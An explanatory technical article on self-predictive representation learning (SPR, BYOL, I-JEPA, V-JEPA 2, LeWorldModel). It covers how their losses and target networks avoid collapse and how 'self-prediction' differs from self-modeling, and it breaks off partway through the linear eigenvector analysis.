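# Self-predictive representation learning and self-modeling in neural networks

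## What does "self" mean in self-supervised, self-predictive and self-model?

Self-Predictive Representations (SPR) is a machine-learning method that trains a game-playing program "to predict its own latent state representations multiple steps into the future" (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020, *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*). It belongs to self-predictive representation learning, a family of techniques in which a neural network learns useful summaries of its input by predicting the summaries it will make of other input. Self-modeling is a different line of research that aims to build machines that learn about themselves, for instance about the shape of a robot's body or the activity inside a network.

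The states an SPR agent predicts are states of an Atari game, and only the encoding of them belongs to the agent. A reader without the background will probably take the SPR sentence to describe self-modeling, since an agent that predicts its own states sounds like one that knows something about itself. Judging how much it matters that the encoding is the agent's own requires a few terms.

### The vocabulary, with a cart on a track

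A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, then applies a nonlinear function. The intermediate values are the network's activations. A system's internal state includes its activations, its weights and any memory it carries from one moment to the next, but not the input it receives from outside.

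Suppose a camera films a cart on a straight track, and a program can push the cart left or right. The program receives each frame as 100 brightness values. An encoder, the first part of the program's network, turns the frame into two numbers, such as (0.30, 0.90). This pair is the frame's embedding, also called a "latent" or "representation" in papers. Nobody specifies what the two numbers should mean, but if training goes well, one of them may come to follow the cart's position. The policy is the program's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and in this case it chooses to push right. A world model is a learned predictor of how the environment changes. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) describes it as a compact model that a system can use for planning and control. In this example, the world model takes the embedding and the push and predicts the next frame's embedding, (0.40, 0.90).

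When the next frame arrives, the encoder turns it into (0.50, 0.90), which serves as the training target. The loss measures how far the prediction was from this target. Here it is the squared distance between the two pairs, 0.01. Training repeats this over many frames, each time shifting the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The target can change while the rest of the setup stays the same. If a person had labeled the second frame "cart near the middle" and the network had to produce that label, this would be ordinary supervised learning. If the network had to produce all 100 values of the second frame, the target would be an observation. When the target is the embedding, the method is called latent prediction, and the network being trained also produces its own targets. An encoder that output (0, 0) for every frame would let the network predict every target perfectly,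 but the embeddings would contain no information about the frames. Researchers call this failure collapse.

Textbook notation can also blur whose state is meant. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that keeps an internal state $z_t$, uses it to choose an action, $a_t = \pi(z_t)$, and updates it when a new observation $o_{t+1}$ arrives. The environment has its own hidden state, $w_t$. Under the common simplifying assumption that an observation fully reveals the hidden state, Murphy uses one letter for all three, with $s_t = o_t = w_t = z_t$. This doesn't harm the algorithms, but the same symbol can then mean both "the agent's state" and "the state of the game", so a reader can miss that a phrase like "its own latent state representations" leaves unclear whose state it is.

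### How SPR got its name

Self-Predictive Representations (SPR) adds a prediction task to an agent that is already learning to play Atari games from rewards. The agent's encoder turns the current screen into an embedding, and a small world model uses that embedding and the agent's next actions to predict embeddings up to five steps ahead. The targets are embeddings of the screens the agent then saw, produced by a target network, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the original's. Schwarzer and colleagues call the method self-predictive because its objective is predictive and its targets come from this copy of the agent's encoder.

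In the version of SPR without data augmentation (randomly shifting and recoloring frames), each update sets the copy's weights to a weighted average, 99 percent their old values and 1 percent those of the encoder being trained. The version with augmentation produced the headline result, a median human-normalized score of 0.415 across 26 games after about two hours of play. Its averaging coefficient is zero, so the target network is the current encoder, which training treats as a constant when computing weight changes (a stop-gradient). One of the two stated reasons for the name therefore barely describes the version that scored best, although the word "own" describes it more literally, if anything.

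Later work made the name more general. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, treat self-prediction as a condition that an encoder $\phi$ may or may not meet. Write $h$ for the history of observations and actions so far, $a$ for the next action and $z'$ for the next embedding. The condition is

$$P(z' \mid h, a) = P_z(z' \mid \phi(h), a),$$

which means that someone who knows the current embedding and the action gains nothing, for predicting the next embedding, from the rest of the history. Ni and colleagues pair this with a requirement that the embedding also suffice to predict the expected reward, and they identify the pair with a notion that Li and colleagues had introduced in 2006 as "model-irrelevance". Apart from the encoder itself, nothing in these conditions concerns the agent.

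*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) divides methods that learn by predicting dynamics into self-predictive methods, which predict embeddings of future observations, and observation-predictive methods, which predict the observations themselves, meaning pixels or sensor readings. In this area, "self" is therefore the opposite of "observation", and "embedding-predictive" would have been a clearer name.

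Self-prediction is much older than SPR. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, count temporal-difference learning as an example and trace that method to a 1988 paper by Sutton. In temporal-difference learning, an agent corrects its estimate of future reward by using the reward it has just received plus its own estimate one step later, so part of the target comes from the estimator. Calling this self-prediction is Tang and colleagues' interpretation, and researchers in 1988 may not have used the word. They also note that reward ties the estimate to something outside the network, while nothing obvious constrains an embedding that only has to match another embedding.

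Deep reinforcement learning already used lagging copies of a network to stabilize its reward estimates. In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) say this technique inspired the moving-average target in their method for images. SPR then used the same idea in game-playing agents.

### Five things the prefix can refer to

In "self-supervised learning", "self" refers to the data. Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra explain in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021) that the training signal comes from the data itself. The system learns to predict a hidden part of its input from the visible part, without human labels. They prefer the term to the older "unsupervised learning", which they consider misleading because this kind of training involves far more feedback than ordinary supervised training. BERT, a language model from Google, learns this way by predicting masked words.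 The correct words come from the text and do not depend on BERT.

That last point fails when the learner's own encoder computes the targets. Bootstrap Your Own Latent (BYOL) takes two randomly altered views of an image and uses one to predict the embedding of the other. A slowly averaged copy of BYOL's own encoder computes that target embedding, so changes to the encoder's weights gradually change the right answer too. Grill and colleagues note that they use "bootstrap" in its idiomatic rather than statistical sense, since each improved version of the network supplies the targets for a further improvement. SPR also belongs in this category, as does the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which likewise compares prediction and target as embeddings. The categories overlap, because all of these methods are also self-supervised in that nobody labels the data. Murphy treats BYOL and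 JEPA among world models, alongside an entry headed "Self prediction (self distillation)", which combines two of the senses by describing a model of the environment whose targets come from the learner itself.

For a robot, the self can be its body. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that learns which points in space its body fills in a given state, accurate to about one percent of the workspace. The robot can then plan a movement without trying it out first.

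A network without a body can still learn to predict its own activations. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar and colleagues (2024) gave image and text classifiers an extra output for this purpose. When classifying a digit, for example, the network must also predict the activations of chosen layers during the same pass, and training adds the prediction error to the classification loss. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) distinguishes this work from robot self-models and proposes a variant in which the network predicts how an intervention on its internal structure would change its behavior.

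Finally, a system can predict its own behavior. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that requires too much computation for any real computer, learns to predict its own actions. It uses these predictions in place of the exhaustive planning done by AIXI, the idealized agent it builds on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes such agents as holding beliefs about which policy they are running. In practice, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned language models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations, work that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) covers in its discussion of self-modeling.

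The cart program could take on any of the five objectives, provided that the cart counts as its body.

| What "self" refers to | Example | What the cart program would have to predict |
|---|---|---|
| The data | BERT | The hidden right half of a frame, from the left half |
| The learner's encoder | BYOL, SPR | The embedding of the next frame, (0.50, 0.90) |
| The body | Chen and colleagues' robot | Whether the cart covers a given point when its wheels are in a given position |
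| Internal states | Premakumar and colleagues' classifiers | The activations of the encoder's middle layer on the present frame |
| Behavior | Self-AIXI | Whether the program is about to push left or right |

Authors use "self-prediction" to mean different things. The NeurIPS tutorial *Self-Supervised Learning* defines it as predicting one part of the data from the rest, as BERT does. Tang and colleagues use it in representation learning to mean predicting future embeddings. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Self-AIXI, defines it as predicting the agent's own stream of actions.

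SPR and Self-AIXI are both called self-predictive, but only Self-AIXI has to predict the agent's own actions. SPR's world model receives those actions as input, from training data that records which buttons the agent pressed, and predicts only what the game does next. Its prediction task therefore never requires it to determine whether the agent plays erratically or with perfect regularity.

### The target and what the network learns

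The table sorts systems by what they learn to predict, but whether a system has a self-model depends on what it carries information about after training, which the table doesn't show. A self-model is a learned component that carries information about the system it belongs to (its body, internal states, competence or behavior) and that the system can use.

The training target does not determine what information the embedding carries. The collapsed cart encoder, which gives (0, 0) for every frame, has the network's own output as its target and a loss of zero, yet its embedding carries no information about the track or the program. Ni and colleagues show formally that a constant encoder trivially satisfies their next-embedding condition, which is why they require something else alongside it.

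The opposite mismatch is also possible. Suppose a network has to predict the next frame of the cart film, pixel by pixel, without being told which way the program pushed. The target is now purely external. But the cart's next position depends on the push, so a network that had learned how the program tends to push would predict better than one that had not. Whether training would produce this knowledge is an empirical question, which the word "self" in the method's name does not help answer.

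Even when the target is plainly the system's own behavior, it can be unclear what the system has learned. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) considers language models that, after fine-tuning, gave fairly accurate reports of how heavily they weighed different factors in a choice. Such a model might be monitoring its decision as it makes it, or it might be retrieving a fact about itself that the fine-tuning stored, much as a person can know they are a cautious driver from being told so. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) judges the evidence to be mixed on the wider question of whether language models have privileged access to themselves, meaning a way of learning about themselves that is not equally open to an outside observer.

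SPR's method is enough to identify its prediction target, which is an embedding of a screen the agent later saw. What the encoder learns by predicting that embedding depends on how the training works, especially on what keeps the encoder's representations from collapsing.

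## How do latent-prediction methods such as BYOL, SPR and JEPA work?

All latent-prediction methods train a network to predict the embedding of one part of the data from another part. They differ in how they choose the two parts and in which network computes the target.

### BYOL

Bootstrap Your Own Latent (BYOL) learns from single images. Given a photograph of a dog, it makes two altered copies, called views. It crops a random patch for each view, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, and may mirror, recolor or blur it. One view might show the dog's head in gray and the other its back in orange.

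Two networks process the views. The first is the online network, the one that gradient descent trains, and it has three stages. An encoder turns the first view into 2,048 numbers. A small network called the projector reduces these to 256, and another small network, the predictor, turns the 256 into a guess at the target network's output for the second view. The target network has an encoder and projector of the same design, with different weights, and no predictor. BYOL scales the guess $q$ and the target output $z'$ to length 1 and takes the squared distance between them:

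$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \frac{q}{\|q\|} - \frac{z'}{\|z'\|} \right\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(q, z').$$

The loss is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 2 when they are at right angles. BYOL then swaps the views, computes the loss again and adds the two results.

The step ends with two updates. An optimizer changes the online weights $\theta$ to lower the loss, treating the target output as a constant. The target weights $\xi$ then move slightly toward the online ones:

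$$\xi \leftarrow \tau \xi + (1-\tau)\theta.$$

In the main experiment of Grill and colleagues, $\tau$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 by the end of training. At 0.996, the target network's weights are roughly an average of the online network's weights over its last 250 updates. After training, the researchers keep only the online encoder.

Researchers judge the encoder by linear evaluation. They freeze it and train a linear classifier on its embeddings, using labels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, BYOL reached 74.3 percent accuracy with a standard ResNet-50 network, 1.3 percentage points above the previous best self-supervised result for that network. Training the same network on labels from the start gave 76.5 or 78.9 percent, depending on the training recipe.

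### SPR and PBL

In SPR, time passes between the input and the target. The program draws six consecutive screens from the agent's stored experience, together with the five actions that link them. The encoder turns only the first screen into an embedding, a 7-by-7 grid with 64 numbers in each cell. A small network called the transition model, $h$, takes this embedding and the first action and outputs a prediction of the next embedding. It then takes its own prediction and the second action, and so on:

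$$\hat z_{t+1} = h(z_t, a_t), \quad \hat z_{t+2} = h(\hat z_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \quad \dots$$

Errors can therefore build up over the five steps, and the encoder has to supply an embedding that remains useful at the fifth. Meanwhile the target network encodes each of the five screens that really followed. As in BYOL, projectors compress both sides and a predictor acts on the online side only. Writing $\hat y$ for the results on the online side and $\tilde y$ for the targets, the loss is

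$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPR}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} \cos(\hat y_{t+k}, \tilde y_{t+k}),$$

which reaches its minimum of −5 when all five predictions point exactly the right way. Schwarzer and colleagues multiply it by 2 and add it to the loss from which the agent learns to estimate reward. Both losses change the encoder.

SPR had a much higher median score over the Atari games when it predicted several steps ahead. The median was 0.415 with five steps of prediction, 0.301 with one, and 0.271 with none, where the network only matched two augmented versions of the same screen, much as BYOL does. The last two medians are below the 0.346 of the same agent without any SPR loss, but the corresponding means are higher (0.570 for one step and 0.507 for none, against 0.480 without the loss). Schwarzer and colleagues warn that a handful of games usually determines the median. Their 0.415 was a record for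 the benchmark when they published it, but later agents have passed it.

An earlier method, Predictions of Bootstrapped Latents (PBL), used embeddings of future observations as targets for a reinforcement-learning agent. According to Grill and colleagues, PBL trains one encoder to summarize the agent's history and another to encode future observations, and each supplies targets for the other. Gradient descent trains both encoders, so PBL has no slowly averaged copy of either. PBL was built for settings with many tasks and plentiful data, whereas SPR used 0.01 percent as much data.

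### I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2

BYOL requires someone to choose suitable alterations to the data. A dog in a photo is still recognizable after cropping and recoloring, but the equivalent for sound isn't obvious. A task that depends on color may also suffer if training teaches the encoder to ignore color. JEPA can avoid the need for such alterations by hiding part of the data and leaving the rest unchanged.

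*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced the image version, I-JEPA. I-JEPA divides a picture into small square patches, 256 of them in one of the larger models. It randomly picks four rectangular target blocks, each covering 15 to 20 percent of the picture, and a context block covering at least 85 percent, then removes from the context block any patch that is also in a target block. The context encoder processes only the patches that remain in the context block. The target encoder processes the whole picture, and I-JEPA then selects that encoder's outputs for the target blocks, so the embedding of a hidden patch can reflect everything around it. The paper calls encoding the picture before selecting the target blocks crucial for targets at a high semantic level.

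The predictor receives the context embeddings and a marker for each hidden patch that gives its position, and it outputs an embedding for every hidden patch. It does this four times, once for each block. The loss is the squared distance between predicted and target embeddings, summed over the patches of a block and averaged over the four blocks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{i=1}^{4} \sum_{j \in B_i} \| \hat s_j - s_j \|^2.$$

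Gradient descent trains the context encoder and the predictor. The target encoder's weights are again a moving average of the context encoder's.

I-JEPA's best linear score on ImageNet was 81.1 percent. BYOL scored 74.3 percent with a much smaller network and smaller images, and reached 79.6 percent in 2020 with a bigger ResNet. Comparing I-JEPA with masked autoencoders (MAE), which also hide patches but predict their pixels, is more informative because both were tested with the same network design. MAE scored 77.2 percent after 1,600 passes through the data, and I-JEPA scored 79.3 percent after 300.

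Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, apply the method to video and explain why predicting embeddings might be better. A model that predicts pixels has to account for the exact position of every blade of grass in a field, which nobody could predict. An embedding can leave the grass out and keep the path of a moving object. Their program cuts a clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, hides some of them, and trains on

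$$\| P_\phi(\Delta, E_\theta(x)) - \text{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \|_1 ,$$

where $x$ is the clip with blocks missing, $y$ is the full clip and $\Delta$ marks the missing positions. $E_\theta$ is the encoder, $E_{\bar\theta}$ is its moving average, $P_\phi$ is the predictor, and sg is the stop-gradient. The distance is the sum of absolute differences, and only the missing blocks count toward it. The largest encoder had about a billion parameters, and the training videos came to more than a million hours.

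### Why the encoder's own average became the target

An embedding can leave out everything, not just the grass. In the cart example, the program predicted (0.40, 0.90), the target was (0.50, 0.90), and the loss was 0.01. If the encoder halves every embedding and the world model's predictions shrink to match, the prediction becomes (0.20, 0.45), the target becomes (0.25, 0.45), and the loss becomes 0.0025. The loss has fallen by three quarters, although the program predicts the cart no better than before. Repeated halving would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

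Scaling all vectors to length 1, as BYOL and SPR do, rules out that solution. When Schwarzer and colleagues removed the scaling, SPR's median score fell to 0.040, barely better than random play. Even with scaling, the encoder can still give every input a vector that points in the same direction. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) call this complete collapse in *LeJEPA* and distinguish it from dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings vary but use only a few of the available dimensions. For example, if the cart encoder's second number were 0.90 on every frame, its embedding could record only the cart's position.

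Before BYOL, the leading methods prevented collapse with negative pairs. They trained the encoder to give similar representations to two views of one image and different representations to views of different images, which a constant encoder can't do. These methods usually had to compare many images at once, and networks learned shortcuts. Crops of one photograph tend to share its mix of colors, so a network can tell images apart by color alone unless training distorts the colors. Removing color distortion lowered ImageNet accuracy by 22.2 percentage points for SimCLR, which uses negative pairs, and by 9.1 for BYOL.

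Grill and colleagues wanted to know whether negative pairs were necessary. The simplest alternative is a target that the trained network cannot influence, so they froze a randomly initialized network and trained a second network to predict its embeddings. Collapsing to a constant output would not minimize the second network's loss, because the targets vary from image to image. Linear classifiers scored 1.4 percent on the frozen network's embeddings and 18.8 percent on those of the network trained to predict them.

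Grill and colleagues report as an empirical finding that a learner can end up much better than the random network it is trained to predict, but they don't fully explain why. A plausible explanation is that predicting the random network's output for one view from another view forces the learner to pick up what the two views have in common, including what the picture shows. The finding suggested training a network on a random target, using the result as a better target for the next network, and repeating. BYOL does this continuously by letting the target follow the learner.

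How fast the target follows turned out to matter enormously. These are the linear scores after 300 passes through ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1 percent:

| Target network | $\tau$ at the start | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random, never updated | 1 | 18.8% |
| Moving average | 0.999 | 69.8% |
| Moving average | 0.99 | 72.5% |
| Moving average | 0.9 | 68.4% |
| The current online network, with stop-gradient | 0 | 0.3% |

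The last row shows that a stop-gradient alone does not prevent collapse in this setup. A moving-average target alone doesn't either. When Grill and colleagues kept it but removed the predictor, accuracy fell to 0.2 percent.

Their explanation assumes that the predictor is always optimal, so it outputs the average target embedding given the online embedding. The remaining loss is then the variance of the target given the online embedding, $\text{Var}(z' \mid z)$. Discarding information can never reduce this variance, since $\text{Var}(z' \mid z) \le \text{Var}(z' \mid c)$ for any constant $c$. If the cart's position influences the target and the online embedding omits it, the predictor can only average over possible positions, which raises the loss. Collapsing the online encoder therefore doesn't lower the loss while the target still varies. Making the target constant could lower the loss,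 but the target network receives no gradient. It only moves toward the online network, and so picks up what that network has learned to encode.

This argument assumes that the predictor stays close to optimal, which it won't if the target changes abruptly. Grill and colleagues hypothesize that the slow average is there mainly to prevent this. They tested the idea by removing the target network and making the predictor learn faster instead. Accuracy was 66.5 percent when they raised only the predictor's learning rate and 52.5 percent when they solved for the best linear predictor at each step, both far from collapse. When they raised the learning rates of both the predictor and the projector, accuracy was only about 25 percent. These results fit the hypothesis but do not prove that the collapsed solution is unstable in general.

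So the "own" in "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" reflects a choice about optimization. The method needs a target that carries information and changes slowly enough for the predictor to follow. A frozen random network never changes, but it carries information in a poor form. A lagging copy of the network being trained carries it in a better form as training goes on, and is already available.

SPR also supports this reading. Schwarzer and colleagues tried nine values of $\tau$ on ten games, and with augmentation, performance clearly peaked at $\tau = 0$, the setting where BYOL collapses. (Their pseudocode swaps the two coefficients of the averaging rule, so anyone who copies it and sets $\tau$ to 0 will get a target network that never changes.) Without augmentation, the choice of $\tau$ made less difference, and no value caused training to fail. They hypothesize that learning from reward protects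 the encoder from collapse, since an agent that can't tell one screen from another can't estimate rewards well either. The stop-gradient still mattered. When they let gradients flow into the target, so that the encoder could learn to make its future embeddings easier to predict, the median score fell from 0.415 to 0.278, below the 0.346 of the agent with no SPR loss.

### Targets from a frozen encoder

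A frozen network that already encodes images well should make a more useful target than a frozen random network, and an equally safe one. DINO-WM, a world model for planning, takes this approach. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes it as predicting how embeddings from DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on about 124 million pictures, will change. Training DINO-WM doesn't change DINOv2, so the targets cannot collapse, but the predictor is limited to what DINOv2 encodes.

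V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-control version of V-JEPA 2, works similarly. Assran and colleagues froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, at four frames per second. The predictor receives the embeddings of the frames so far, the gripper's position at each frame, and the movement commands. It predicts the embedding of the next frame. A second loss term measures the error when the predictor's output is fed back in to predict one step further.

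The researchers set the arm a task by giving the program a photograph of the goal. The program samples many sequences of movements, predicts the embedding each would lead to, and keeps the sequences that end closest to the photograph's embedding. It refines these over several rounds, carries out the first movement, and plans again. In reaching tasks, the gripper ended within 4 centimeters of its goal in two laboratories that do not appear in the training videos.

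V-JEPA 2-AC takes its target from an encoder that the same team trained, while DINO-WM takes its target from DINOv2, which another team trained. The training step has the same form in both. SPR also predicts the next frame's embedding from the current one and an action, but there would be no reason to call it self-predictive if its target network were DINOv2.

### LeWorldModel and training without a target network

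Even researchers who work on JEPA have criticized moving averages and stop-gradients. Balestriero and LeCun compare the search for ways to prevent collapse to a game of Whac-A-Mole, in which researchers combine safeguards without a theory of why they work. The loss is also hard to interpret when the target changes with the learner, because a low value can mean good predictions or easy targets.

Their alternative, LeJEPA, adds a penalty that directly forces the embeddings of different inputs to spread out into an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. They chose this distribution because of a proof about training a simple classifier on the embeddings for a task not known in advance. Among embeddings with the same total variance, an even spread gives the most stable linear classifier. For two common kinds of nonlinear classifier, the isotropic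 Gaussian is the unique distribution that minimizes the error the paper analyzes.

It is difficult to check the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions, so the penalty, called SIGReg, checks its shadow along many random directions. A cloud is an isotropic Gaussian exactly when every such shadow is an ordinary bell curve. Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026), in *LeVJEPA*, give the formula. Take one direction and let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the positions of the $n$ embeddings along it. The function

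$$\hat\varphi(t) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{i}tp_1} + \dots + e^{\mathrm{i}tp_n}}{n}$$

captures the whole distribution of these positions. For a bell curve it would be $g(t) = e^{-t^2/2}$. The penalty for this direction measures the gap between the two functions,

$$\int g(t)\,\bigl|\hat\varphi(t) - g(t)\bigr|^2\, dt,$$

and SIGReg is the average of this over all the random directions. For the collapsed cart encoder, which outputs (0, 0) on every frame, every position is 0 and $\hat\varphi(t)$ is 1 for all $t$. The integral then comes to about 0.41 in every direction. For a large batch of embeddings that really are Gaussian, it is close to 0.

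LeWorldModel uses this penalty to train a world model. The encoder turns each video frame into 192 numbers, $z_t$, and the predictor takes these and the action and outputs a prediction of the next frame's embedding, $\hat z_{t+1}$. The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \| \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \|^2 + \lambda \, \text{SIGReg}(Z),$$

where $Z$ is the batch of embeddings and $\lambda$ is normally 0.1. The same encoder computes the input and the target, with no moving average and no stop-gradient. Training can therefore make the target easier to predict, the very thing that hurt SPR, and only the second term stands in the way of collapse. Maes and colleagues describe this protection as provable. The proof covers embeddings that satisfy the penalty, though, while training minimizes a weighted sum, so a $\lambda$ that is too small could in principle still let the encoder collapse.

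In the table, the third and fourth columns can vary independently.

| Method | Input | Target: embedding of | What computes the target | What happens between input and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | One view of an image | Another view | Moving average of the learner | Random cropping and recoloring |
| PBL | The agent's history | Future observations | A second encoder, trained by gradient descent | Time passes in the environment |
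| SPR | A screen and up to five actions | Each of the next five screens | Moving average of the encoder, or the current encoder with stop-gradient | The game responds to the actions |
| I-JEPA | The visible part of an image | The hidden blocks | Moving average of the encoder | Nothing; the program hides part of the image |
| V-JEPA 2 | The visible part of a clip | The hidden blocks | Moving average of the encoder | Nothing; the program hides part of the clip |
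| V-JEPA 2-AC | Frames, gripper positions, commands | The next frame | The frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder | The arm moves for a quarter of a second |
| LeWorldModel | Frames and an action | The next frame | The current encoder, with gradients | The scene responds to the action |
| DINO-WM | Frames and an action | The next frame | The frozen DINOv2 encoder | The scene responds to the action |

LeWorldModel did not collapse. Maes and colleagues trained a separate decoder that could redraw the scene from the model's 192-number embedding, although LeWorldModel itself is not trained to reconstruct pixels. In Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block into position, a linear readout of the block's angle had a correlation of 0.90 with the true angle. The correlation was 0.98 for DINO-WM, whose embeddings are much larger, and 0.75 for PLDM, an earlier model that also trains its encoder from scratch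 but needs a seven-term loss.

They also used the models for planning, in the same general way as V-JEPA 2-AC. LeWorldModel did better than both rivals on Push-T and on a task with a two-jointed arm, but DINO-WM was slightly ahead at moving a cube with a simulated 3D robot. LeWorldModel came last in the simplest environment, where an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that the penalty may be the cause, since it pushes the representations to fill a round cloud in 192 dimensions even though few things vary in the scene. If so, the distribution that is best when the task is unknown can be a poor fit for a particular simple world. They also report that LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, but this comes from using about 200 times fewer tokens per frame and has little to do with the missing target network.

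None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a moving-average target, because the models differ in other ways. LeJEPA scores 79 percent on ImageNet, about the same as I-JEPA's 79.3 percent with the same network design. Kuhn and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect with LeVJEPA, a video encoder without a target network. They compared it with a V-JEPA 2 that they retrained on the same clips, a small fraction of the original V-JEPA 2's training data. LeVJEPA matched or beat the retrained model with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation. But LeVJEPA also discards 95 percent of the patches in every clip, which in their tests raised its ImageNet accuracy from 33.9 to 47.6 percent, and it matches views of a single stretch of video instead of predicting hidden blocks.

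The closest thing to a controlled test is a small study by Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*. They trained JEPA world models in simple simulated environments, some with a moving-average target and some with an older penalty that keeps the embeddings varied and uncorrelated, and then had the models plan routes to a goal. In a room with a dividing wall, the models with the penalty succeeded in 55 percent of trials when the training movements were small and 89 percent when they were large, compared with 46 and 43 percent for the models with the moving average. In a maze, the penalty models succeeded in 54 percent of trials and the moving-average models in 4 percent. The encoders had only 2.2 million parameters and learned from 1,000 recorded trajectories per environment, so a moving average may still be adequate for V-JEPA 2, which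 has several hundred times as many parameters and was trained on a million hours of video.

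## What does a network learn by predicting its own future embeddings?

The BYOL and SPR experiments show that latent prediction can work without collapse, but they don't show what the embeddings contain. Tang and colleagues used algebra to answer this for a simple case with a linear network, an environment with finitely many states, and an agent with a fixed policy. Roughly, the encoder tends to learn the features that are most predictable from one step to the next. The agent's policy affects which features these are, because its actions help determine what happens next.

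### Why the embeddings don't shrink to nothing

Suppose the cart's track has only four positions. At each step the program pushes the cart one position left with probability 1/4, one position right with probability 1/4, and otherwise does nothing. A push against the end of the track has no effect. The transition matrix $T$ has a row for each current position and a column for each next one:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

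With so few states, the encoder can be a lookup table $\Phi$, with one row per state and $k$ columns. A state's row is its embedding. If $x$ is the current state, written as a column of zeros with a single 1, its embedding is $\Phi^\top x$. A $k$-by-$k$ matrix $P$ predicts the embedding of the next state $y$, and the loss is

$$L(\Phi, P) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\| P^\top \Phi^\top x - \Phi^\top y \bigr\|^2 .$$

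Setting $\Phi$ to zero makes this loss zero, so the loss alone can't explain why training produces anything useful. Tang and colleagues therefore analyze the path that training takes. They assume that $P$ is always the best predictor for the current $\Phi$, as if it learned infinitely fast. They also apply a stop-gradient, which treats the target $\Phi^\top y$ as a constant when computing the gradient for $\Phi$. Their model has no slowly averaged target network.

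Under these two conditions $\Phi^\top\Phi$ never changes. This matrix records the lengths of the columns of $\Phi$ and the angles between them. The proof is short. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $\Phi P$, which determines the predictions. Because $P$ is optimal, $\Phi^\top G = 0$. Because the target is a constant, the encoder moves in the direction $-GP^\top$. Therefore

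$$\Phi^\top \dot\Phi = -\Phi^\top G P^\top = 0,$$

where the dot means rate of change. The rate of change of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is this matrix plus its transpose, which is also zero.

If the encoder halved every embedding while the stop-gradient held the targets fixed, the predictor would have to double its weights to compensate, and the loss would not change. An optimal predictor already rescales and mixes the existing columns as well as possible, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by adding something those columns don't express. Without the stop-gradient, halving the embeddings also halves the targets, and the loss falls.

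Tang and colleagues tested both conditions in 100 randomly generated environments, using two-dimensional embeddings whose columns started out perpendicular. The columns stayed nearly perpendicular when both conditions held, but began to line up when gradients flowed into the target or when the researchers added noise to the optimal predictor.

Real predictors are never exactly optimal. Tang and colleagues suggest that they may come close enough because the predictor is usually much smaller than the encoder and can learn faster. This fits the BYOL experiments in which a faster predictor prevented full collapse without a target network. But Tang and colleagues also found that the columns partially collapse with learning steps of realistic size, so the theorem holds only approximately in practice.

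### Why training favors the leading eigenvectors

To work out where $\Phi$ goes, Tang and colleagues add two assumptions. The columns of $\Phi$ start out orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are at right angles to one another, and the training data contain every state equally often. Leaving out a constant factor, the equations become

$$P = \Phi^\top T \Phi, \qquad \dot\Phi = (I - \Phi\Phi^\top)\, T \Phi P^\top .$$

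$T\Phi$ holds the average next embedding for each state. The factor $(I - \Phi\Phi^\top)$ removes the part that the current columns of $\Phi$ can already express, and the remainder changes the encoder. Learning stops when the remainder is zero, which happens when the columns span the same space as $k$ eigenvectors of $T$.

An eigenvector of $T$ assigns a number to each state such that, after one step, the expected number is the current one multiplied by a fixed factor, the eigenvalue. The four-position track has four:

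| Eigenvalue | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | What the numbers record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Nothing |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.65 | How far left or right the cart is |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | Whether the cart is at an end |
| 0.15 | 0.27 | −0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 | A pattern that alternates along the track |

The left-right feature fades slowly, since a cart at the far left will still be on the left a step later. The alternating pattern is almost gone after one step.

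If $T$ is symmetric, so that moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back, the sum of the squared entries of $P$ never falls during training. Tang and colleagues write this sum as the trace objective

$$f(\Phi) = \operatorname{Tr}(P^\top P).$$

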